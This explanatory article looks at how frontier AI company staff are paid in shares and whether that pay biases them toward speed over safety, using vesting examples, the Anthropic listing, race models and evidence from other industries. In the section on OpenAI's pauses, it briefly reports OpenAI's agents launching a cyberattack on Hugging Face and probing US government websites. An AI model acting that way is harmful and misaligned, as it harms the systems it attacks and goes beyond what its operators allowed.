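# Equity pay at frontier AI companies and whether it biases staff toward speed

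## How AI company staff are paid in shares

Equity pay is part ownership of a company, given to employees as shares or a right to acquire shares, on top of a salary. Young technology companies have long used it to attract people they could not afford in cash. The frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, use it on an unusual scale. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Some of these companies grew in value so fast that engineers a few years into the job and some administrative staff came to hold shares worth millions of dollars.

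Employees of frontier AI companies help decide how quickly to build and release systems that many of them consider dangerous, and their shares are worth more if the company grows quickly. Critics see this as a conflict of interest, because a private interest could influence a judgement the employees are trusted to make, whether or not it does. Others reply that staff care more about the mission than the money, or that shareholders have their own reason to avoid disaster. Much of the dispute depends on how large the holdings are and what employees must do to turn them into cash.

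### Options, share units and profit units

An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $5 and the share later trades at $50, the holder can pay $5 for something worth $50. The option is not worth exercising while the share trades below $5. Options therefore reward only a rise in the share price. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, options covered about 1.77 billion shares at an average exercise price of $2.91, compared with an offer price of $83, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

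A restricted share unit (usually called a "restricted stock unit", or RSU, in American documents) is a promise to give an employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually a set length of service. Private companies often also require that the company first list on a stock exchange or find a buyer, because staff would otherwise owe income tax on shares they could not sell. The employee pays nothing for the share, so a unit keeps some value even when the share price drops. Companies tend to move from options to units as they grow, because an option granted when the share price is already high may never pay out.

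From 2019, OpenAI's business arm had a "capped-profit" structure under a non-profit parent, and staff received profit participation units instead of shares. These units were claims on part of the company's future profits, up to a limit. In practice, employees treated them much like shares because investors were willing to buy them at prices that followed OpenAI's valuation. The company's reorganisation in October 2025 replaced the units with ordinary stock.

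Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, provides for a Class E share for employees other than the co-founders. The share gives them a vote on a few limited matters but no economic rights.

### How a grant becomes the employee's own

Employees earn their granted equity over time, most often four years, in a process called vesting. An employee who leaves normally loses any equity that has not vested. Many vesting schedules begin with a cliff, an initial period of service, traditionally a year, during which nothing vests. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it for new staff that December, the Wall Street Journal reported, so new employees began to earn equity immediately. Companies also make further grants to existing staff, sometimes expressly to retain them, so a valued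 employee may always have some unvested equity.

Before a company lists on a stock exchange, its shares have no market price. Its valuation comes from funding rounds and equals the price investors pay per new share multiplied by the total number of shares. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $183 billion, which includes the new cash (Anthropic, 2025). The new investors therefore bought about 7% of the company. By May 2026 the valuation was $965 billion, according to *anthropic stock*, a page run by Forge, a marketplace for private shares.

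The number of shares in a grant does not change when the company's valuation does. An employee who received $1 million of Anthropic RSUs in September 2025 would have held roughly $5 million worth by May 2026, or somewhat less after dilution from the new shares created in each funding round.

Staff of a private company can seldom sell their shares whenever they like. Their main chance is a tender offer, a sale in which investors or the company buy shares from employees, usually at a set price and with a limit on how much each person may sell. If the company lists on a stock exchange, its shares can be traded publicly, but there is normally a lock-up period during which insiders may sell only some of their shares or none. The lock-up is meant to stop the price from falling because many shares are being sold at once.

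### One grant from hiring to cash

A hypothetical engineer joins an AI company when its shares are worth $10. She receives 48,000 options with an exercise price of $10, vesting over four years with a one-year cliff. On her first day the options would gain her nothing, since she would pay $10 for a $10 share. If she left after eleven months, she would keep none of them.

An employee's first 12,000 options vest together after twelve months, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. At the end of the second year, the company holds a tender offer at $40 a share and lets staff sell a fifth of what has vested. She exercises and sells 4,800 options for a gain of $30 each, or $144,000. A year later, the company lists at $100. The lock-up rules let her sell 10% of her remaining options on the first day and another 35% three months later, when the price has dropped to $70.

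| Months since hiring | Share price | Cash received so far | Vested but unsold | Unvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 12, the cliff | $20 | $0 | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| 24, after the tender offer | $40 | $144,000 | $576,000 | $720,000 |
| 36, after first-day sales | $100 | $532,800 | $2,419,200 | $1,080,000 |
| 39, after the second sale | $70 | $1,440,000 | $885,600 | $540,000 |

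All amounts are before tax and after the $10 exercise price. On the day of the listing, she is worth about $4 million on paper. Three months later she has $1.44 million in cash, and the rest of her holding is worth about the same. If she resigned then, she would forfeit the $540,000 in the last column. She could keep the $885,600, though companies often give leavers only a short time, commonly 90 days, to find the money to exercise vested options.

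If the company had given her RSUs, the timetable could have been the same, but she would have paid no exercise price and the grant would have had value from the first day.

### The Anthropic listing of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the combined wealth of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each, and cites a CNBC estimate that at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more.

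EconoTimes calculated the $232 billion by adding the two staff totals in the final prospectus, 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under RSUs, and multiplying by the $83 offer price. Staff would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, which lowers the average only slightly, to about $43 million before tax.

None of the RSUs in the count had yet met their service condition. At $83 each, they come to about $85 billion, so more than a third of what the press described as staff wealth depended on people staying at the company. Some of the options had probably not vested either.

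In another respect the total is too low, because it leaves out shares that employees already owned outright. The lock-up terms allow a rough estimate of how many. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) described a first-day limit of 10% of the locked-up securities belonging to non-founder directors and officers and to current and former employees and consultants. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gave the final maximum as 315 million shares. If that was a tenth, the whole group held about 3.15 billion, about 350 million more than the options and RSUs account for. However, the group includes more than current staff, so the extra shares cannot all belong to current staff.

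First-day selling is unusual. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) noted that traditional listings often bar insiders from selling for several months. Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and Fore reported that a further 35% would become eligible after the company's results for 2026. According to MarketWatch's reading of the prospectus, the rest can be sold in stages over the following year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the first-day allowance, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, staff used.

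Anthropic had also considered making rank-and-file employees sell shares through preset trading plans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Employees using such plans set the terms of their sales in advance, so they cannot time them based on what they later learn at work. Companies more commonly let staff trade in short windows after each set of financial results.

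### Why the average misleads

There may be no one at Anthropic who holds close to $44 million. The prospectus gives totals for the whole staff, with no breakdown by person. The best-known attempt at a breakdown is by Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies and estimates holdings with a model. *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* (Firoz, 2026) reports Hill's estimates that about 5,100 employees have more than $1 million, 2,800 have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives Hill's exact figure for the top group as 598, which is compatible with CNBC's "at least 400".

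Neither Anthropic nor Hill appears to have published a median holding, but Hill's bands allow a rough estimate. Just over half of the employees, 2,800 of 5,300, hold more than $10 million, so the median is probably a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. The bands also imply that the other 2,500 hold at most $23 billion between them, a tenth of the $232 billion. These estimates depend on Hill's model, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives 2,800 as an upper figure. If the true number were a few hundred lower, the median would fall below $10 million.

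American rules require listed companies to publish the annual pay of their median employee. A newly listed company starts with its first full year after listing, which for Anthropic is 2027. Anthropic's figure will not include wealth built up from earlier share grants.

The spread comes mostly from hiring dates. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so more than four fifths of the staff joined while the company's valuation was rising fastest. Hill's founder, Andrew Benson, told CNN in remarks that Firoz quoted, "Being early is more important, in terms of a financial outcome, than being senior." A junior researcher hired in 2023 may hold many times as much equity as a senior manager hired in 2026.

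The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* cited unnamed experts for estimates of employees' holdings by year of hiring: nine figures for the nearly 300 people hired in 2023, $100 million to $150 million for those hired in 2024, and $10 million to $35 million for later arrivals. It is plausible that earlier hires hold more, but the amounts are too high to fit Hill's figures. If everyone who arrived in the last two years held at least $10 million, more than 4,000 employees would have that much, but Hill counted 2,800.

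### Pay at the other companies

The $44 million figure for Anthropic is the market value of an accumulated holding. Most figures for its competitors cover one year's stock pay, valued when the company granted it, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that stock pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. OpenAI staff have sold equity through tender offers, one of which was pending when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. A year later the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.5 billion of staff equity, and in October 2025 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, according to press reports at the time. The company had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so holders who could have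 sold more evidently preferred to keep a good part of their stake.

Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent, Alphabet, whose profits come largely from search advertising. Alphabet's 2024 annual report recorded $22.8 billion of stock pay for about 183,000 employees, an average of $124,000. It gave no separate figure for DeepMind, where senior researchers surely receive far more. Meta's 2024 report recorded $16.7 billion for about 74,000 people, an average of $225,000. Both companies are publicly traded, so employees can generally sell shares soon after they vest, except during the closed periods around results. Median pay for 2024, including salary, was about $332,000 at Alphabet and $417,000 at Meta, according to the companies.

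xAI's staff now hold their equity in SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 made millionaires of about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees, Firoz reported. That is about 20%, compared with Hill's estimate of 96% at Anthropic. SpaceX also staggered its lock-up, with 12.9 billion shares still to be released by mid-2027 after the first release, according to Reuters.

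| Company | What staff hold | Average or count | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Options and RSUs in a newly listed AI company | $44 million average holding, November 2026 | Press arithmetic on a company filing |
| Anthropic | The same | 600 people above $100 million | Outside estimate from a model |
| OpenAI | Shares in OpenAI, with sales through tender offers | $1.5 million average stock pay, 2025 | Press report |
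| Google DeepMind | Shares in Alphabet | $124,000 average stock pay, 2024, all of Alphabet | Calculated from a company filing |
| Meta | Shares in Meta | $225,000 average stock pay, 2024, all of Meta | Calculated from a company filing |
| xAI | Shares in SpaceX | 4,400 millionaires among 22,000 staff, 2026 | Press estimate |

AI companies differ as much in what their share value depends on as in how much equity they grant. A delay to one AI model could move Anthropic's share price considerably. The same delay at DeepMind would probably affect its researchers' shares less, because they hold shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other businesses.

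### Paper wealth and sold wealth

Paper wealth is the market value of shares a person still holds, and it changes every day. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day, closed that day at $97.17 and ended the next at $88.30. At those prices, the staff's options and RSUs were worth about $312 billion, $272 billion and $247 billion, a drop of about $12 million per person in two days of trading. Fore put the combined wealth of staff and co-founders at $433 billion at the first close and closer to $350 billion at about $88. Those two totals must use different share counts, because the fall in price alone would have reduced $433 billion to about $392 billion. Fortune reported that the stock was about 45% above its offer price by 4 December.

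Once an employee sells shares, nothing the company does afterwards can reduce the money they received. Anthropic's seven co-founders realised nearly $2 billion in the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026), but almost all of their wealth was still in unsold shares, which Fore valued at about $19.9 billion each. At Cerebras, an AI chip maker that had listed six months earlier, the shares that employees kept had fallen sharply by November, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

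Unvested equity is paper wealth that also depends on its owner keeping the job. A headline figure for an employee's wealth is therefore a poor guide to how much she could lose. If the invented company's share price fell from $70 to $35, the engineer's remaining options would lose about $830,000 in value, but she would still have her $1.44 million in cash. A colleague with an identical grant who had sold nothing would lose about $1.7 million and have no cash from it.

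## What a slowdown costs an employee

An employee's financial interest in speed is the value her holdings would have if the company moved fast, minus their value if it slowed down. The difference is usually far less than the holdings' full value, because a slower company would still be worth a lot. If a pause cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, an employee with the average holding of $44 million would lose $4.4 million. Someone near the estimated median would lose about $1 million.

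Shares an employee has already sold do not count towards her financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, and unvested equity counts only if she expects to stay long enough to earn it. If the share price drops during a pause and then recovers, she loses nothing unless she had planned to sell before the recovery.

### Influence on the decision

An employee loses the $4.4 million no matter who orders the pause. Her opinion affects her wealth only if it might change the decision. Her expected stake in what she argues for is $4,400 if she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the decision, and $880,000 if she has a 1 in 5 chance.

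| Person | Holding | Loss if the price falls 10% | Chance of tipping the decision | Stake in her own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on an unrelated team | $44 million | $4.4 million | 1 in 1,000 | $4,400 |
| Recently hired safety tester | $2 million | $200,000 | 1 in 5 | $40,000 |
| Senior manager | $44 million | $4.4 million | 1 in 5 | $880,000 |
| Anthropic co-founder | $19.9 billion | $2 billion | 1 in 5 | $400 million |

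The chances and the tester's and manager's holdings are invented. The co-founder's holding comes from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, which put each founder's stake at about 240 million shares. The founders have promised to give away most of their stakes, which may reduce their personal interest.

By this calculation, the conflict of interest is concentrated among leaders and the people who judge whether a model is safe to release. A tester can gain or lose more money from her own judgement than an engineer who is twenty times richer can from his. Testers' findings sometimes stop a release. OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026).

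Anthropic's voting rules also give the most power over general shareholder matters to the people with the largest holdings. Under Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on these matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. However, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

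One objection is that the arithmetic leaves out how companies form opinions. Executives hear what staff think, and thousands of small interests in the same direction could shift the mood of a whole company, because a shared bias doesn't cancel out in a large group the way individual errors tend to. For example, if 1,001 employees vote and each is equally likely to favour speed or caution, the majority favours speed half the time. If money raises each person's chance of favouring speed from 50% to 53%, the majority favours speed about 97% of the time.

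The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that money shifts staff opinion by a few points and that staff opinion influences the people who decide. Not all staff favour speed. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to support a way of deliberately slowing AI development, the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 reported in *突传利空，事关AI* (2026). They wanted a measure that would also bind their employers' competitors, which would probably cost them less than a pause by their own employer alone.

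### Speed and beating rivals

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a formula to distinguish pausing alone from pausing together. In their model of two competing AI firms, a firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. They assume α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance equally.

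This example assumes α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, chosen only for illustration. A firm at full speed adds one unit of capability a year, and both firms start with a profit of 1.

| What the firms do for a year | The first firm's profit afterwards |
|---|---|
| Both race | 1.11 |
| Both pause | 1.00 |
| The first firm pauses alone | 0.67 |

A joint pause leaves the first firm's profit about 10% lower than racing would have, and pausing alone leaves it 39% lower. If the share price followed profit, an employee with $44 million in shares would lose about $4 million in a joint pause and $17 million if the firm paused alone. The extra $13 million is the employee's financial stake in beating the rival. An agreement that binds both firms would remove that stake, but the employee would still lose the $4 million.

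Fudenberg and Koh then ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capability is ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, but it becomes unstable when the risk is high, and the leader then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

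In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game was stylised, so the result is weak evidence about how executives behave, but it suggests that fear of losing can push people towards risk whatever their general attitude to it.

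AI companies have mostly asked for slowdowns that would include their competitors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower development if Anthropic's peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers at several companies urging governments and rivals to impose restraint they felt unable to exercise alone.

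People with a large financial interest in beating rivals would act this way, but so would people with no shares who sincerely believed that a lone pause would give the lead to someone less careful. The two motives cannot be distinguished from public statements.

### Options and awards tied to a valuation

Because an option cannot be worth less than zero, the owner of a newly granted one may profit from a gamble that hurts shareholders.

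Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and an early release is equally likely to send them to $150 or $20. The average outcome is $85, so a shareholder loses an average of $15 a share. An employee whose options have an exercise price of $100 gains $50 per option if the release goes well and nothing if it goes badly, an average of $25. If the company waits and the price stays at $100, she would gain nothing by exercising them.

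The asymmetry shrinks when the share price is far above the exercise price. At Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91, a 10% fall from the $83 offer price would cut an option's value by about 10.4%, so its owner has nearly as much to lose as a shareholder. The argument is stronger for recent grants with an exercise price close to the current share price.

Awards tied to valuation targets can have a stronger version of the same effect. Tesla's shareholders approved one for Elon Musk in November 2025. Tesla mainly sells cars, but it also develops AI for self-driving and humanoid robots, and Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI. The award has twelve parts of about 35 million shares each. According to Tesla's proxy statement, Musk earns each part only if the company reaches a market value target, which rises from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last, and also meets an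 operating goal, such as delivering a certain number of robots or reaching a certain level of profit.

Suppose Tesla had met the first operating goal and was worth $1.9 trillion. A rise of about 5% would then earn Musk 35 million shares, while a fall of 50% would not take away any shares he had already earned under the award. He would still lose heavily on the Tesla shares he owns outright, so his overall incentive is less lopsided than the award alone. The staff grants at Anthropic and OpenAI discussed earlier vest mainly with length of service, so targets of this kind raise more concern about chief executives than about engineers.

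### Shares in several competitors

An employee who moves from one AI company to another may keep vested shares in the first. DeepMind's staff have an indirect stake in a competitor, because Alphabet is a large investor in Anthropic. There seem to be no published figures on how many AI staff hold shares in a rival, or how much they hold.

Owning shares in several competitors weakens an employee's financial interest in beating rivals, because it reduces her loss if her company pauses alone. Suppose she has $20 million in her own company and $20 million in its main competitor. If her company pauses alone, its shares might fall by 10% while the competitor's rise by 5%. She would lose $2 million and gain $1 million, for a net loss of $1 million, while a colleague with all $40 million in their own company would lose $4 million. But if both companies slowed down and both share prices fell by 10%,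 each employee would lose $4 million, so holding shares in both companies would not reduce the loss.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares ordinary competition with the extreme case in which rivals act to maximise their combined profit. It finds that competing firms may release AI too early when there is an advantage in being first, but may also wait too long because they can learn from a rival's experiments for free. So combining the interests of rivals would not slow every release.

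Some race models include a term called enmity for how much a competitor minds losing to another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) draws on this idea in a model where each firm can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. Owning shares in a rival should reduce enmity, since the owner gets some of the prize even if the rival wins. But the reduction would be very small for an employee with $40 million of her employer's stock and a few thousand dollars' worth of a competitor's.

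### Whether slowing down lowers the share price

All of these sums assume that a slower company is worth less. A partial test of that assumption came in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him. On Monday, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, closed down 3.3%, and its competitor AMD fell 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

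Shares in some of the companies that buy those chips rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet had risen almost 2% during the morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon had fallen about 1.6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they already had. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought Meta and others could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

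If Luria is right, a DeepMind researcher paid in Alphabet shares could gain from an industry-wide slowdown, which would give her a financial reason to favor one. One day's trading is weak evidence for this. Investors were also worried about oil prices and interest rates, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite index fell only 0.56%. Luria also doubted that any slowdown had begun, since no company had announced a halt to training.

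Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time, but traders could bet on the companies' value through contracts on Hyperliquid, an online exchange. After the weekend's news, the OpenAI contract fell 7% and the Anthropic one 2.8%, according to 张's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*. A 2.8% fall would take about $1.2 million off a $44 million holding. The OpenAI figure is harder to interpret because Altman had said the same weekend that the company would not list in 2026, which could have lowered the price by itself. The article also quoted the CNBC journalist Deirdre Bosa, who argued that both companies' valuations depended heavily on continued progress at the frontier.

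Investors still paid more for Anthropic two months after Amodei's essay. Each co-founder's stake rose from about $14 billion before the listing to $19.9 billion at the offer price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's legal duty to balance profit against the good of humanity might lead some investors to discount the stock. Some may have done so, but Mowshowitz thought the registration statement played down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He inferred from it that the company expected to lose to rivals unless it could use AI to improve its own AI. Buyers may have paid $83 because they did not expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

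### When firms gain from a slower race

A slowdown can also be good for the companies involved. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the result.

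When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, but firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

In an invented example, a safe win is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −150 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 70% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is then 30 minus 105, or −75, while the expected value of losing to a rival is −105. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose to a rival.

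According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the same article, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may support regulation partly because shared limits relieve the pressure to keep up.

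The finding weakens the claim that slowing down must cost an employee money, but it has two limits. The first company needs a promise that rivals believe, and a pause it can end at any time does little to convince them. The gain in the model also includes a lower chance of catastrophe, which investors may not price in. A commitment could therefore leave a company better off in the long run but lower its share price on the day of the announcement, and an employee who planned to sell that month would lose money.

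In the model, giving every firm more money always brings AGI sooner. This can make the result safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but it makes the result more dangerous when there are more.

### OpenAI's pauses and shelved release

OpenAI slowed down three times between July and October 2026. The first pause came after OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated that pause to July.

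The second pause began after OpenAI's agents acted in unexpected ways while searching government websites. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Condon reported OpenAI as saying that it would resume only once it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The third case was the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

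There appears to be no published account of how investors reacted to any of the three. The 7% fall in the OpenAI contract came between the two pauses and followed different news.

A rough estimate suggests that delay alone would cost an employee only a small fraction of her equity. If all of a company's future profits arrived eleven days late, and investors discounted future money at 15% a year, the company would be worth about 0.45% less. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $45,000, or about $125,000 if the delay lasted a month. The estimate leaves out the loss of customers or a technical lead to a competitor during that month, which could cost far more.

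OpenAI's postponement of its stock market listing also means employees must wait longer to sell their shares freely, even if the delay doesn't change the shares' value. Until the company lists, they depend on tender offers. Altman said it was not a suitable time to list given the developments in AI safety, and that the company was under no pressure to do so, Securities Times (证券时报) reported.

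## What other industries show about stock pay and risk

People with a large financial interest in speed do not necessarily act differently because of it. No published study appears to have examined whether equity pay changes decisions at AI companies, so the closest evidence comes from drug makers, banks and other employers. Most of it concerns chief executives, because American listed companies must publish what their top executives earn.

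All such studies must account for the fact that companies choose how to pay. A board that wants a bold strategy may grant options, hire a bold chief executive and approve risky projects. Options and accidents would then be correlated even if the options had no effect. The more convincing studies look for pay changes caused by something outside the company.

### Product recalls

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees food, medicines and medical devices. Using data from 2004 to 2011, they measured how much of each executive's pay came as options over two years, then checked whether the company recalled a product in the following year (Gilroy 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*).

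Companies that relied more on options had more recalls. Raising options from 25% to 75% of a chief executive's pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to an article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). This is probably a relative increase, in which case a company with a 10% chance of a recall would go to 13.5%.

The researchers think options encourage aggressive decisions over thorough ones because their payoff is one-sided. The link was strongest for chief executives new to the job and nearly absent for founders. However, the companies set their own pay, so the boldness of their boards could explain part of the result. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, since a company that looks harder for faults may recall more products.

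Launching a drug or medical device is fairly similar to releasing an AI model. In both cases, leaders weigh more testing against an earlier launch, and customers bear much of the harm if the leaders get it wrong. But the study did not cover restricted stock, which makes up a large part of staff equity at Anthropic. Adam Wowak told Gilroy that restricted stock arguably gives a more balanced incentive, because its owner loses money when a risk turns out badly.

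The result for founders may also be relevant to Anthropic, whose co-founders still control the company. Wowak suggested that founders care more about protecting their company than about a large payout. That would make them careful about faulty products, but a founder who thinks the company will fail if it falls behind could protect it by moving faster.

### Banks before 2008

Many politicians and economists blamed bankers' pay for the financial crisis. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this idea on 98 large American banks and financial firms. They calculated how many dollars each chief executive stood to gain at the end of 2006 from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. They then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences in size, valuation and earlier performance.

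Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake had lower returns. A stake about 4.7 times as large (one standard deviation on the study's logarithmic scale) was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Neither options nor cash bonuses had a clear link with returns once the researchers accounted for other differences between banks.

The chief executives also lost a great deal of money. The median executive's shares and options were worth more than eight times a year's pay at the end of 2006, and more than three quarters of the executives reported no share sales over the next two years. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these executives took risks they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders.

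The main result depends on measuring stakes in dollars. When the researchers used the percentage of the bank each executive owned, they found no significant link with share returns. A dollar stake also grows when a bank does well, so several years of risky lending could have produced both a chief executive's large stake in 2006 and a crash in 2008. The study allowed for share returns in 2006 but not for returns over the whole boom.

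In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argued that executives' losses at the end of a boom should be weighed against what they earned during it. They studied the top five executives at each of two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. When Lehman collapsed, its chief executive, Richard Fuld, still held shares that had been worth $931 million at their peak, but he had collected about $523 million from bonuses and share sales since 2000.

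| Millions of January 2009 dollars | Holdings in 2000 | Bonuses, 2000–2008 | Share sales, 2000–2008 | Left after the collapse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns chief executive | 360 | 88 | 289 | 12 | 28 |
| Four other Bear Stearns executives | 438 | 239 | 817 | 17 | 636 |
| Lehman chief executive | 301 | 62 | 461 | 0 | 222 |
| Four other Lehman executives | 300 | 102 | 389 | 0 | 191 |

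The last column subtracts the holdings in 2000 from everything the executives received or kept, and rounding accounts for small differences. Both teams made large net gains, while shareholders who held the banks' stock throughout lost most of their money. The case is weakest for James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns for almost the whole period. He gained only about $28 million over nine years, and in 2008 he still held more than twice as many shares as he had sold in the previous eight years.

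#### Why the two studies lead to different conclusions

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that banks failed because their chief executives' interests differed from those of shareholders, which suggests that giving executives more shares would not have saved the banks. Bebchuk and colleagues found that executives could profit from a strategy that might eventually destroy the company, because they sold shares every year and kept the money.

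Suppose a risky strategy lets an executive take out $50 million a year instead of $20 million, but has a 10% chance each year of a collapse that would wipe out $100 million of her unsold shares. On average, the strategy brings her an extra $30 million a year and costs her $10 million, so it is a good bet for her. If the collapse comes, an observer who looks only at her $100 million loss will conclude that she had a strong incentive to be careful.

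Both studies accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because they would otherwise have sold more shares. The studies disagree about what this implies for pay. Different pay would have changed little if the executives simply misjudged the danger. But if the chance to sell early made them more willing to accept the danger, the remedy is to make executives wait longer for their money, as later bank rules on deferred pay do. Waiting periods have limits, though. Bear Stearns and Lehman already made executives wait five years for most share awards, but long-serving executives had older awards becoming available every year.

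Bebchuk and colleagues say they showed that executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, not that the incentive changed any decision. They also chose to study two banks that had failed. Executives at banks that survived may have sold just as many shares. If so, the sales would not explain which banks took the worst risks.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) also warned that shares stop working as an incentive when a bank's equity is almost worthless. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a bank has $5 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets, the shareholders bear the first $5 of losses, and lenders or taxpayers bear the rest. Bhagat and Bolton therefore wanted banks to fund themselves with much more equity. Without that, an executive whose interests match the shareholders' may still take risks that are bad for everyone else.

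#### How far the banking evidence applies to AI

The mismatch between shareholders and outsiders applies most directly to AI companies, and it doesn't depend on debt. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion. Early selling happens at AI companies too. OpenAI's current and former staff have already cashed out billions of dollars through tender offers.

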